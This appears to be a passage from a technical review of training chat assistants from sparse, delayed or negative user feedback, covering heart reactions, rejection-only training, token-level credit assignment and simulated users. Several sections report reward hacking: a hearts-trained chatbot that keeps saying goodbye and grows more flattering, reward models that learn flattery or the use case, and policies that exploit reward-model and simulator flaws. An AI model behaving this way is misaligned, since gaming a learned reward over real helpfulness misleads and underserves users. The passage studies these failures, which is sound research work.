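$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\log\frac{p'}{1-p'}-\log 111,\qquad \log 111\approx 4.7.$$

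| Prediction | Real chance of a heart |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.02% |
| 10% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.9% |
| 90% | 7.5% |

The correction shifts every prediction's log-odds by the same amount, so it never changes which of two messages ranks higher. A developer who only picks the best of several answers can skip it, but it matters when predictions are averaged. Raising a message's chance of a heart from 0.1% to 0.2% raises the uncorrected prediction from 10% to 18%, while raising the chance from 7.5% to 7.6% raises the prediction from 90.0% to 90.1%. Both changes bring in one extra heart per thousand messages, but the first adds about 60 times as much to the uncorrected average.

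Han and colleagues report an average prediction of 2.2% for the chatbot before it was trained for hearts, about 22 times the real rate. The average would have been 10% if every message had the same chance of a heart. It was probably lower because a few messages attract most of the hearts, or because the fixed prompts differed from ordinary traffic. Each prediction has to be converted to a real rate before averaging, because converting the average would give 0.02%, which is five times too low.

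Discarding most of the unhearted messages loses surprisingly little precision. Wang, Zhang and Wang (2021), in *Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data*, prove that when one outcome is very rare, a model's precision depends on the number of rare cases and hardly at all on the total. Collecting 100,000 hearts takes about 100 million messages. In the simplest case, estimating a single heart rate, keeping only 900,000 of the unhearted messages makes the standard error about 5% larger than keeping them all. Keeping only 100,000 makes it 41% larger. These figures assume 100,000 different hearts, because copying a heart adds no information.

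### A missing heart is not a dislike

The reward model treated every message without a heart as a 0. If users like half of all messages, about half of those zeros are for messages that somebody liked, and a few may be for messages that will get a heart later.

Statisticians call this learning from positive and unlabelled data. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning from positive and unlabeled data*, describe the standard way to think about it, which separates liking a message from reacting to it:

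$$P(\text{heart}\mid x,y)=e(x,y)\;P(\text{liked}\mid x,y).$$

The factor $e$, called the propensity, is the chance that someone who likes the message sends a heart. If $e$ is the same for all messages, the heart rate is proportional to the share of people who like a message, so ranking by predicted hearts matches ranking by liking. The heart rate is lower than that share, but dividing by $e$ corrects it. The ranking is also correct under a looser condition that Bekker and Davis discuss, in which people react more readily to messages that are more widely liked.

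A farewell can get more hearts than an answer that more users like, if the users who like the farewell send hearts more often. Suppose 80% of users like a correct answer about train times and 60% like a warm goodbye, but those who like the answer send a heart once in 1,000 times and those who like the goodbye send one three times in 1,000. The answer then gets a heart 0.08% of the time and the goodbye 0.18%. Even with unlimited data, a reward model would correctly learn that goodbyes get more hearts. In Meta's data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart.

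*Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) reports that real data often violate the assumption of a constant propensity. It estimates a separate propensity for each example and uses it in training, which gave better results when the propensity varied. In the train example, dividing 0.08% by 0.1% and 0.18% by 0.3% recovers the original 80% and 60%. The method needs the propensity to depend only on things the developer has recorded, and not on something unrecorded such as the user's mood. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) warns that modelling is otherwise impossible until the missing information is available. A developer could get round this by asking a random sample of users whether they liked a message and comparing their answers with the hearts.

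### Training the chatbot for hearts

Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. Rewards for helpfulness and safety had weights of 0.7 and 0.3 throughout. At each step the model wrote four answers to a prompt and trained on the best-scoring one, with a KL penalty to limit drift. They then randomly assigned users to one version.

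| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average predicted heart rate | 2.21% | 2.60% | 2.93% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness scores come from another reward model, trained on annotators' comparisons. The paper reports falls of 4% and 16%, but such percentages mean little when the zero point is arbitrary. The differences are easier to interpret because the Bradley–Terry model converts them into preference rates. A gap of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the original chatbot's answer about 56% of the time. Against the milder version, they would prefer it about 52% of the time.

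The responses barely changed in length but became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. In one conversation, a user kept typing gibberish and the more heavily trained version kept saying goodbye. The mildly trained version answered a greeting by wishing the user a wonderful day and signing off.

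The repeated goodbyes follow from the propensity problem. The reward model had accurately learned which messages tend to get hearts, and the chatbot shifted toward writing those messages. Han and colleagues limited the damage by lowering the weight on hearts. They also suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high, so that a goodbye would earn the reward when the user really is leaving.

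*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a later report from Meta, found much the same with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It describes 15 versions of a model for chatting with invented characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common, and the report connects this pattern with the flattery OpenAI had found in ChatGPT. Users seldom gave one to a clarifying question, even when it led to a good answer, so the reward model came to rate long answers above questions. The ratio of positive to negative reactions also varied between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the reward model could score well by identifying the use instead of judging the answer.

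Nie and colleagues concluded that such models were unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning. Their main reward came from paid annotators. They used predicted thumbs-up and the predicted chance that the user would write again within ten minutes only as extra scores for choosing which answers to imitate.

### Why a million prompts are barely enough

In the test of hearts, each version answered at least a million prompts, but at a rate of 0.1%, a million prompts bring only about 1,000 hearts. The mildly trained version earned about 1,097. The difference between two such counts has a standard error of about 46 from chance alone, so the 95% interval runs from 7 to 187 extra hearts, or an improvement of 0.7% to 19%.

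If the true improvement were 10%, a test of this size would detect it only 59% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 1.6 million prompts per version. If users reacted to 10% of messages instead of 0.1%, about 15,000 prompts per version would be enough.

The result for the heavily trained version is much more certain, with an interval from 19% to 37%. Both intervals are too wide to check the reward model closely. Its predicted improvements, 18% and 33%, are higher than the measured ones, but each falls inside its interval.

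The intervals are probably too narrow as well. Han and colleagues calculated them as if every prompt were independent, but they assigned whole users to each version. A few people who put hearts on everything could account for much of a difference of 97. The lower end of the interval is so close to zero that even a small correction for this could make the 9.7% improvement indistinguishable from chance.

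### Weighting the rare label

A developer can also keep all the data and give the rare label more weight, as KTO allows through $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$. With $n_D$ and $n_U$ as the numbers of desirable and undesirable answers, Ethayarajh and colleagues found by experiment that it is generally best to choose weights so that

$$1\le\frac{\lambda_D\,n_D}{\lambda_U\,n_U}\le\frac{3}{2}.$$

The rule gives more weight to desirable answers because most benchmarks reward good answers more than they punish bad ones. For a task such as preventing toxic output, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest giving more weight to undesirable ones. Accuracy depends on this balance. On data with equal numbers of each label, doubling $\lambda_D$ lowered accuracy on school mathematics from 53.5% to 43.0%, and halving it lowered accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard from 52.6% to 30.5%.

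The team used the rule in an experiment on whether KTO needs data from preference pairs. They discarded increasing shares of the desirable answers before training a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, which left many undesirable answers without a preferred counterpart. When they discarded 90%, one desirable answer remained for every ten undesirable ones, and they set $\lambda_D$ to 13.33. The resulting model still did better than one trained with DPO on all the pairs.

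The test stops at that ratio, and Meta's hearts are a hundred times rarer. With one heart to 999 other messages, the rule would give each heart a weight of 999 to 1,499, so a single accidental heart would count as much as a thousand ordinary messages. Training would also be uneven, because few batches would contain a heart. Ethayarajh and colleagues used batches of 32 examples, and 95% of such batches contain a desirable answer when one example in eleven is desirable, but only 3% do when one in a thousand is. The other 97% would only push the model away from messages that users mostly had no objection to, and the occasional batch with a heart would push back about a thousand times as hard. Wang and colleagues describe a similar danger in weighted estimation, where one example with a very large weight can dominate the result.

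Discarding most of the unhearted messages first avoids the jerkiness. If enough are discarded to reach the one-to-nine ratio of Meta's reward-model data, the weight falls to between 9 and 13.5, within the range the experiment covered. On average the two labels have the same relative influence on the model as before, but nearly every batch contains both. The other difference from the KTO test remains, because each undesirable answer in that test had lost a comparison and an unhearted message has not.

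### When every answer fails

Rare success causes a different problem for GRPO, which compares each answer's reward with its group's average and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 1% of the answers a model writes to a hard prompt are good. If it writes eight, the chance that all eight fail is $0.99^8$, or about 92%. When they all fail, every reward equals the average, so every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

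In a group with exactly one success, the successful answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. That is a useful signal, but the model would have to write 69 answers for an even chance of at least one success. If users give hearts to 0.1% of answers, it would have to write 693, and a real user sees only one answer.

A reward model avoids this problem by giving eight unsuccessful answers eight different scores. But dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantages in a group of nearly identical scores as large as those in a group with real differences, so the model may learn the reward model's errors. Nie and colleagues therefore chose prompts on which their model's answers received widely varying scores. Choosing prompts with low average scores had worked badly, because long conversations scored lower regardless of quality, and romantic and other role-play made up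 four times its proper share of the selection.

With a fixed penalty for each failure, even a group of eight failed responses changes the model. Whether this improves the model depends on which responses gain the probability that the failed ones lose.

### Where the probability of a rejected answer goes

A language model gives each option a score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. Suppose it chooses among four drafts, and training lowers the log-probability of one rejected draft, $r$. A gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the logits by

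$$\Delta z_r=-\eta\,(1-\pi_r),\qquad \Delta z_i=\eta\,\pi_i\quad\text{for every other draft } i.$$

Each of the other drafts gains in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely one gains the most. The table shows one step with $\eta = 1$.

| Draft | Before | After rejecting the rude draft | After rejecting the short draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 60% | 70.8% | 45.4% |
| Medium | 25% | 20.8% | 36.2% |
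| Long | 10% | 7.2% | 12.5% |
| Rude | 5% | 1.3% | 5.9% |

Rejecting the rude draft lowers its probability by less than 4 points but raises the short draft's by almost 11. The medium and long drafts become less likely, although neither was rejected. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect. It proves that the most likely of the remaining outputs always gains probability, and shows that the effect is more severe when the rejected output was already unlikely. *SPS* (2026) extends the argument from single tokens to whole answers.

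When the rejected draft is the model's most probable one, as in the last column, its lost probability spreads across all the other drafts. This is a reason to prefer rejections of the current model's answers to rejections logged from an older model. An answer that the current model has just written tends to consist of words to which it assigns high probability. An older model's log contains text that the current model might hardly ever write, and penalising that text mostly makes the current model's most likely outputs even more likely.

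This process does not favour good answers. If the assistant moves Dana's meeting to Wednesday and the user rejects the draft, the probability taken from Wednesday goes mainly to the model's next guess. That helps if the next guess is Friday, the correct day, but if it is Thursday, the user has to reject that draft too.

### Penalties that know when to stop

The simplest penalty, lowering a rejected answer's log-probability without limit, eventually ruins the model. A logarithm has no lower bound, so training can always reduce the loss further by making the answer less likely. By the formula above, the push on the answer's logit also grows toward its maximum as the answer's probability approaches zero. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) studied this penalty in unlearning, where a developer tries to make a model forget part of its training data. The model drifted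 rapidly from its starting point, its general abilities collapsed and it wrote gibberish.

Unlikelihood training, which Welleck and colleagues introduced in 2019 to stop models from repeating themselves, minimises $-\log(1-\pi)$ for each unwanted token instead. Its push fades as the token becomes rare:

| Probability of the unwanted token | Push from the plain penalty | Push from unlikelihood training |
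|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The method of Zhang and colleagues, NPO, applies a similar brake to whole answers. It is the DPO loss with the chosen answer left out. With $\rho$ as the answer's current probability divided by its probability under the reference policy, NPO multiplies the plain penalty's gradient by

$$\frac{2\rho^{\beta}}{1+\rho^{\beta}}.$$

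The factor starts at 1. With $\beta$ at 0.1, it falls to 0.67 when the answer has become a thousand times less likely, and to 0.18 when it has become ten billion times less likely. A 100-token answer becomes ten billion times less likely when each token loses only about a fifth of its probability. On a benchmark of biographies of invented authors, NPO could make a model forget half of the data while the model stayed usable, whereas earlier methods struggled to make it forget a tenth.

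Even a penalty that fades can make acceptable words less likely. Afanasyev and Iov point out that rejected answers are often fluent and partly correct. If an email's only mistake is the wrong day, a penalty on the whole email also lowers the probability of the correct words. Afanasyev and Iov's loss therefore includes a term that discourages pushing any token of a rejected answer to a very low probability.

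Google DeepMind researchers took another route, which controls where the probability goes as well as how much moves. The objective of Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both*, when there are only rejections to learn from, is

$$J(\pi)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{rejected}}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi).$$

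The KL divergence here has the reference policy first, the reverse of the usual penalty, so it grows quickly when the policy stops writing something the reference policy would write. Let $R(y)$ be the chance that people reject an answer and $\bar R$ the average over the reference policy's answers. Collecting the terms shows that the objective gives the log-probability of each answer a weight of

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\beta-\frac{R(y)}{\bar R}\right).$$

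If $\beta$ equals $1/\bar R$, the best policy is the reference policy with each answer's probability multiplied by its chance of acceptance, then rescaled. In the example of four drafts, if everyone rejects the rude one and nobody rejects the others, the other three have shares of 63%, 26% and 11%, in the same proportions as before, so the squeeze is gone. With a smaller $\beta$, an answer that everyone rejects has a negative weight, and the objective can rise without limit as the answer's probability approaches zero.

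The experimental results are consistent with this account. In simulated control tasks, such as making a humanoid walk, training on rejections alone needed a $\beta$ above 1 and could collapse quickly without the KL term. Training on accepted examples alone worked at any $\beta$, including zero, because it just imitates the examples.

### Training on rejections alone

Several recent studies report that models can learn a great deal from failures alone. In all of them, the reward came from a program that checked the model's answers, mainly to mathematics problems, rather than from people.

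*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) trained two Qwen models either only by penalising their wrong answers or only by reinforcing their right ones. Penalising wrong answers alone often matched or beat PPO and GRPO, which use both. It improved the chance of solving a problem on the first attempt and at least once in up to 256 attempts. Reinforcing right answers alone improved the first attempt but lowered the chance of success over many attempts, because the answers became less varied. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) also found that, on familiar kinds of problem, training only on failures performed about as well as standard training, and that it performed better on some unfamiliar or noisy ones.

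*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) offers a general explanation but no experiment of its own. It argues that a pretrained model already gives good answers some probability, and that errors are easier to list than good answers, so removing the errors leaves mostly good answers. But because of the squeezing effect, the probability taken from errors goes first to the answers the model already prefers. The argument therefore holds best for models whose preferred answers are mostly right.

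Later tests support this. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that penalising failures worked when the model was already strong in the subject, but that reinforcing successes worked better when it was weak. The paper that reported the original result had likewise described its method as refining existing knowledge. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) found that training on only successes or only failures damaged reasoning, and that the benefit of failures alone appeared limited to certain models. Training on failures did help keep answers varied, which fits the last column of the table of drafts, since the penalised answers were ones the models had just written.

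A checker that rejects a sum is right, but a user who rejects an email may be wrong or may object to only one word, and a user who sends no heart may not object at all. The experiment closest to human feedback is by Abdolmaleki and colleagues, who used Gemma, a Google model with 2 billion parameters. The model wrote four answers to each of 500,000 prompts, and a reward model trained on human comparisons marked the best two as accepted and the other two as rejected. Training on the rejected answers alone raised the reward if the KL term was strong enough, but training on both kinds raised it faster. The model trained on both was also the quickest to exploit flaws in the reward model, after which GPT-4 rated its answers lower. Because the labels came from ranking the four answers to each prompt, exactly half were always positive, which feedback from a thumbs-down button would not guarantee.

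## One judgment for a long answer or conversation

Even if every user rated every answer, feedback on long answers would be sparse, because one number covers hundreds of words. The plain policy gradient gives every token of a 500-token answer the same credit or blame, and so does GRPO, now a common choice.

### One false sentence

Suppose a user asks about Venus and gets this answer:

1. Venus is the second planet from the Sun.
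2. It is slightly smaller than Earth.
3. It has two small moons. *(False: it has none.)*
4. Its surface is hot enough to melt lead.

A user reads an answer with three true sentences and one false one, notices the mistake and presses thumbs down. If users approve 60% of answers to this question, the baseline is 0.6 and the reward is 0, so every sentence gets a credit of −0.6. The update makes the three true sentences less likely along with the false one.

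Averaging over many answers corrects this. Suppose the 40% of answers that users reject are exactly those that invent moons. The false sentence then loses 0.6 every time it appears. The sentence about lead appears equally often in both kinds of answer, so it loses 0.6 40% of the time and gains 0.4 the other 60%, which averages to zero.

Longer answers need more ratings when the whole answer gets one score. Suppose an answer has 20 sentences, the model gets each one right half the time, and the score is the number of correct sentences. The update for one sentence contains that sentence's own effect plus noise from the other 19, and the noise has a standard deviation 4.4 times as large as the effect. Averaging over 76 answers brings the noise down to half the effect, compared with 12 for a four-sentence answer. Scoring each sentence separately removes this noise.

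Averaging also works only if good and bad sentences occur in different combinations. If every answer in a log that mentions lead also describes moons that don't exist, the ratings can't show which sentence lowered them.

### Predicting the score from a partial answer

PPO's value function, which predicts the final score from the text so far, offers a way to find the bad sentence. Writing $s_t$ for the prompt and the tokens before token $t$, the simplest form of the credit for that token is

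$$A_t=V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),$$

with the actual score in place of $V(s_{t+1})$ at the end. A sentence gets blame if the expected score falls when the model writes it. The table applies this to the answer about Venus, once with exact predictions and once with poor ones. Both start from an expected score of 0.6.

| Sentence | Equal credit | Exact prediction afterwards | Credit | Poor prediction afterwards | Credit |
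|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second planet | −0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| Smaller than Earth | −0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.55 | +0.05 |
| Two moons (false) | −0.6 | 0 | −0.6 | 0.40 | −0.15 |
| Melts lead | −0.6 | 0 (score) | 0 | 0 (score) | −0.40 |

The false sentence gets all the blame when the value function's predictions are exact. If they are poor, most of the blame falls on the true sentence at the end, because the predictions did not reflect the mistake until the score arrived.

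Value networks trained in the usual way can be this poor. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) tested one on competition mathematics, where a program checks the final answer. They estimated the true value of each partial solution by having the model finish it 256 times. For most of training, the value network picked the best of five possible next steps barely more often than chance. Its errors were also larger later in the solution. The network looked well trained by a standard measure of fit, so a developer might not notice the problem.

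They instead dropped the network and, during training, averaged the scores of nine fresh continuations from each step of an answer. This gave higher accuracy than PPO and GRPO on two mathematics benchmarks. Each training step took up to five times as long as in PPO, but the model needed so few that it matched PPO's best accuracy on the harder benchmark in a third to two-thirds of the time.

These results are from 2024, on models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters. The method needs a program or a reward model to do the scoring, because nine continuations from each of 20 sentences require 180 scores for a single answer, more than a person can supply.

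### Dividing the score by attention

A reward model computes more than a score, and some of what it computes may indicate which words mattered. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used its attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on each token when it forms its output. They took the weights from the last layer, averaged them over the layer's parallel attention heads and rescaled them to sum to one over the answer. If $\alpha_t$ is the weight on token $t$ and $r$ the score for the whole answer, the token's reward is

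$$\hat r_t=c\,\alpha_t\,r,$$

and the last token also receives the remaining $(1-c)\,r$. The developer chooses $c$, between 0 and 1.

The best policy stays the same because the weights sum to one, so the token rewards for a complete answer always add up to the original score, $c\,r+(1-c)\,r=r$. The balance between reward and KL penalty therefore doesn't change either. Chan and colleagues prove the result through potential-based reward shaping, a general theorem about adding rewards that cancel over a whole episode. The guarantee covers only the best policy, so a bad division of the score can still slow training or lead to a worse result.

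The division matters in practice because PPO usually discounts distant rewards when it calculates a token's credit. With a common setting of 0.95 per token, a score that arrives 100 tokens later has a direct weight of 0.6%. The credit for early tokens then depends almost entirely on the value network, whose predictions may be poor. Rewards spread through the text reach early tokens directly.

Chan and colleagues compared their method with giving a single reward at the end and with dividing the reward evenly over all tokens. The table shows the average reward during training.

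| Task | Single reward at the end | Even division | Division by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Dialogue | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

In dialogue, an AI judge preferred the attention-trained model's answers to the ordinary model's 69.3% of the time. Dividing the reward evenly achieved 86% of the gain in reward, without any information about which words mattered. Most of the benefit in dialogue therefore seems to come from spreading the reward out, not from finding the responsible words. The film reviews are better evidence for attention, because dividing the reward evenly did worse there than giving a single reward. Using the attention of the model that wrote the review, instead of the reward model's, also lost most of the gain. On summaries, the differences were within the margin of error.

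Attention weights are still a questionable way to identify which tokens lowered the score. By the last layer, each token's representation already contains information from earlier tokens, so a high weight on the final full stop may reflect the false sentence before it. A weight also shows only how much the model uses a token, not whether the token raised or lowered the score.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that every token's share has the same sign. If the answer about Venus scores −1 and 70% of the attention falls on the false sentence about its moons, that sentence gets −0.7 and each true sentence still gets a penalty of −0.1, though this is smaller than before.

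Several newer methods have the same limit. *ARCA* (2026) multiplies the credit for the whole answer by a weight for each token, derived from quantities the policy already computes while writing. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) divides the score among sentences, then among the tokens in each. Neither method uses negative weights, so no sentence in a rejected answer can receive positive credit.

Other methods estimate how much each token or sentence contributes to the score. According to the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), RED trains a small add-on to a reward model to predict what each token adds, and improves on PPO that gives every token equal credit. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) uses Shapley values from game theory. A sentence's Shapley value is the average change in the score from adding it to every possible selection of the other sentences,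 so it can be negative for the sentence about the moons and positive for the rest. A 20-sentence answer has about a million selections, so the method has to approximate the values. It also uses the reward model to score texts with sentences missing, and these may differ from anything in the model's training data.

*Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) avoids much of this computation by using the reward model's gradient to estimate how much each token matters. It starts from a separate score for each step, which raises the reward for tokens in correct steps and lowers it for tokens in faulty ones. All these methods inherit the reward model's mistakes. If the reward model can't detect that a claim about Venus having a moon is false, dividing up its score won't correctly assign blame to that claim.

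### Asking people to mark the fault

People can also mark the faulty words directly. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, first tested local rewards without people, using an automatic toxicity detector. They rewarded each sentence for how much it lowered the toxicity of the text so far. These rewards add up to the change over the whole text, so together they carried essentially the same information as a single score at the end. Training with them cut the average toxicity of the worst of four samples from 0.192 to 0.081, while training with the single score cut it to 0.130 and produced less fluent text.

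In the main experiment, workers read answers to factual questions and marked three kinds of fault: irrelevant or repetitive phrases, false or unverifiable sentences, and missing information. The researchers trained a separate reward model for each kind and gave the policy a reward after every phrase or sentence. For comparison, the same workers ranked whole answers in the usual way.

Marking errors in one answer and ranking four answers each took a worker about six minutes and cost $1.65 per question, so marking cost four times as much per answer. Two workers agreed on whether a phrase was irrelevant 83% of the time and on whether a sentence was false 92% of the time, although they rarely marked exactly the same words.

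On 200 test questions, people rated the model trained on marked faults better than the one trained on rankings 61 times and worse 49 times, with ties in the rest. Chance could easily produce that gap. The difference in completeness was clearer, with 39 wins to 19. The annotators also found fewer false and irrelevant statements in the answers from the model trained on marked faults.

A developer who uses separate rewards has to balance them against one another, whereas annotators make that trade-off themselves when they compare whole answers. When Wu and colleagues left out the reward for relevance, answers became 76% longer, mostly by copying from the source passages. Giving relevance more weight made answers shorter but less factual.

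The newer evidence is more favourable. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators compared two long answers and highlighted passages they liked or disliked, giving reasons. Annotation took 455 seconds per pair, only 9% longer than the comparison alone, because careful reading took most of the time. A language model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and each rewrite formed a preference pair with the version before it. The two answers in such a pair differ mainly in one passage, so the preference shows what was wrong.

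Human judges gave the model trained on these rewrites an Elo rating of 1634, compared with 1465 for a model trained on ordinary comparisons. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means winning about 73% of the time, but the 95% interval runs from 51% to 81%. A model trained on the same number of pairs as the ordinary comparisons scored 1620, so the gain did not depend on having more pairs. The experiment used one model with 8 billion parameters and feedback on only 277 answers. Ordinary DPO sometimes failed on pairs that were so similar.

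Annotators hardly agreed on which exact passages to highlight. CH-Wang and colleagues point out that nobody asked them to mark every fault, so they may have disliked some passages they left unmarked, and a message without a heart is ambiguous in the same way. Marking passages also suits paid annotators better than users, who seldom even press a button. A user's written complaint does sometimes identify the faulty words, though.

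### Comparing whole conversations

In a conversation, the judgment may come after ten turns, and the value of a turn depends on what follows it. Suppose the user asks the assistant to write an email moving "the meeting with Dana", and there are two such meetings. A draft about the wrong meeting looks more helpful than the question "Which meeting?", but the question leads to a correct email.

Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, argue that raters therefore can't judge such turns reliably without seeing the rest of the conversation. Their method has the model hold two complete conversations from the same starting point, and a judge picks the better one. To assign credit to a turn, the method estimates how likely a conversation that contains it is to win. With $h$ for the conversation so far, $y$ for the next turn and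 $\pi'$ for the policy that produces the rival conversation, this is, leaving out the KL penalty,

$$Q(h,y)=\mathbb{E}\big[P(\text{finished conversation}\succ\pi')\mid h,y\big].$$

A value network estimates the same chance before the turn, and the turn's credit is the difference between the two. The rival conversation starts from the beginning, so a turn that rescues a conversation ruined by an earlier turn gets credit only if the result can compete with conversations that went well throughout. The policy trains against itself. Shani and colleagues prove that, apart from the effect of the KL penalty, an idealised version approaches the von Neumann winner from the section on comparisons, the policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

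They tested the method on conversations in which a teacher explains a topic to a student who has a preferred way of learning. Small language models played both roles, and Gemini Ultra, a large Google model, judged the conversations.

| Comparison | 770 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-conversation reward against turn-by-turn reward | 54.8% | 82.0% |
| Self-play against whole-conversation reward | 71.2% | 86.1% |

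The top row isolates the effect of judging whole conversations, since both sides used a reward model based on Bradley–Terry. Even when the judge of single turns could see how each conversation continued, the whole-conversation reward won 59.2% of a smaller judge's comparisons. Shani and colleagues suggest that single-turn judgments made this way go out of date as the policy changes, because the later turns came from an older version of the policy.

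In a second test, a simulated car dealer tried to sell at the highest price. A dealer trained on judgments of which of two conversations was better averaged 57.1, close to the 58.4 for one trained on the price itself. Comparisons can therefore preserve most of the useful information in a score. Neither test used people as students, customers or judges, so the experiments support the method but don't show how well it works with human preferences.

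### Simulating the rest of the conversation

A developer who doesn't want to wait for ten turns can simulate them. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, score a reply by continuing the conversation several times with a language model in the role of the user, then averaging the results. For reply $m_j$ at turn $j$ and a user with goal $g$, the reward is

$$\mathrm{MR}(m_j)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{later turns}}\big[R^*(\text{whole conversation}\mid g)\big].$$

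The score $R^*$ is the sum of task success, a penalty for the amount of text the user has to read and write, and another language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was. The simulated conversations resemble the continuations in *VinePPO*, except that the user's turns also have to be simulated. The researchers limited the number of simulated turns to save computation, and two further turns gave a good balance between computation and quality.

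They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, with GPT-4o-mini simulating the user. Compared with the same model prompted to ask questions, task performance was on average 18.5% higher and interactivity 46.3% higher. These gains are relative, and some of the scores were low. Mathematics accuracy, for instance, rose from 12.5% to 16.5%. The interactivity gain is weaker evidence, because a language model judged it and a similar rating was part of the training reward.

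The study with people is more convincing. Each of 201 participants wrote a document with one of three assistants over at least eight turns. Compared with the untrained model, the trained one raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time spent by 10.4%.

Training also made the model ask more unnecessary questions. On a separate test, the trained model asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but it did not directly answer 28% of clear ones, up from 10%. One participant complained of having to repeat information.

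### A simulated user is not the user

Whether such gains carry over to real users depends on the simulator. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one 3-billion-parameter assistant with the same algorithm and the same AI judges, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model told to play a user. The other was the same model, fine-tuned on messages that real people had written to chatbots. Then 283 people tried the assistants.

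| Assistant trained with | Win rate against the untrained assistant |
|---|---|
| Role-playing simulator | 50.6% ± 4.2 |
| Simulator trained on real messages | 58.1% ± 3.8 |

The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator earned higher rewards during training, but people could not tell it from the untrained one. On a benchmark of real requests judged by language models, giving the role-playing simulator varied personalities improved the assistant, but it still trailed the one trained with the simulator based on real messages. Building the role-playing simulator on a larger model did not help, though a larger version of the simulator based on real messages produced a better assistant. Using real messages helped most in creative writing and made no significant difference in mathematics or coding, where success depends less on how the user responds.

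This seems to conflict with *CollabLLM*, which also used a role-playing simulator and found gains in tests with people. But its simulator imitated the style of the user's earlier messages, and its reward depended on how the result compared with a reference solution. The participants also wrote documents, which was close to one of the training tasks. Together the studies suggest that role-playing simulators can work for a well-defined task but are unreliable for open conversation.

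*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 customer simulators with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks. On an index of similarity to human behaviour and ratings, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The simulators were too cooperative, gave all their information at the start and rarely objected to mistakes. An assistant trained with these simulators therefore gets little practice with vague or annoyed customers.

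The simulator that scores as most human-like on this index may not train the best assistant. UserLM-8B scored 62.0, below GPT-4o's 71.2 in the role of a customer, yet Suh and colleagues followed UserLM-8B's recipe for their successful simulator. The tasks differ, since UserLM-8B learned from open conversations and Zhou and colleagues gave their simulated customers fixed instructions. The test by Suh and colleagues is more relevant to a developer training an assistant, because it measured how people liked the result.

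Simulators may be safer for testing assistants than for training them. *SimulatorArena* (2025) concludes that they can be an effective, cheap substitute for people in evaluation. Training with a simulator gives the assistant an incentive to exploit the simulator's errors, just as it can exploit a reward model's.

*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) trains simulated users to reply to each of the assistant's turns and evaluate it. This would give developers a judgment of every turn instead of one at the end, but they would have to check those judgments against people's. When Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rate the same conversations as their participants, its overall scores were too high by 18% of the rating scale.

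## Feedback that arrives late

A simulated user replies at once, but a person may take minutes or days. Suppose the assistant writes three emails for a user in one afternoon, and the next morning the user complains that "the email" was wrong. The developer has to work out which email the user means. If training ran overnight, the developer also had to decide whether the user's silence was feedback or only a delay. And by morning a newer version of the model may be in use, so the complaint is about text that the current model might never write.

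### Which response a reaction refers to

When a user clicks a feedback button under a message, the log records which message the feedback is about. Reactions without such a link, such as a complaint several turns later, are harder to match to a message.

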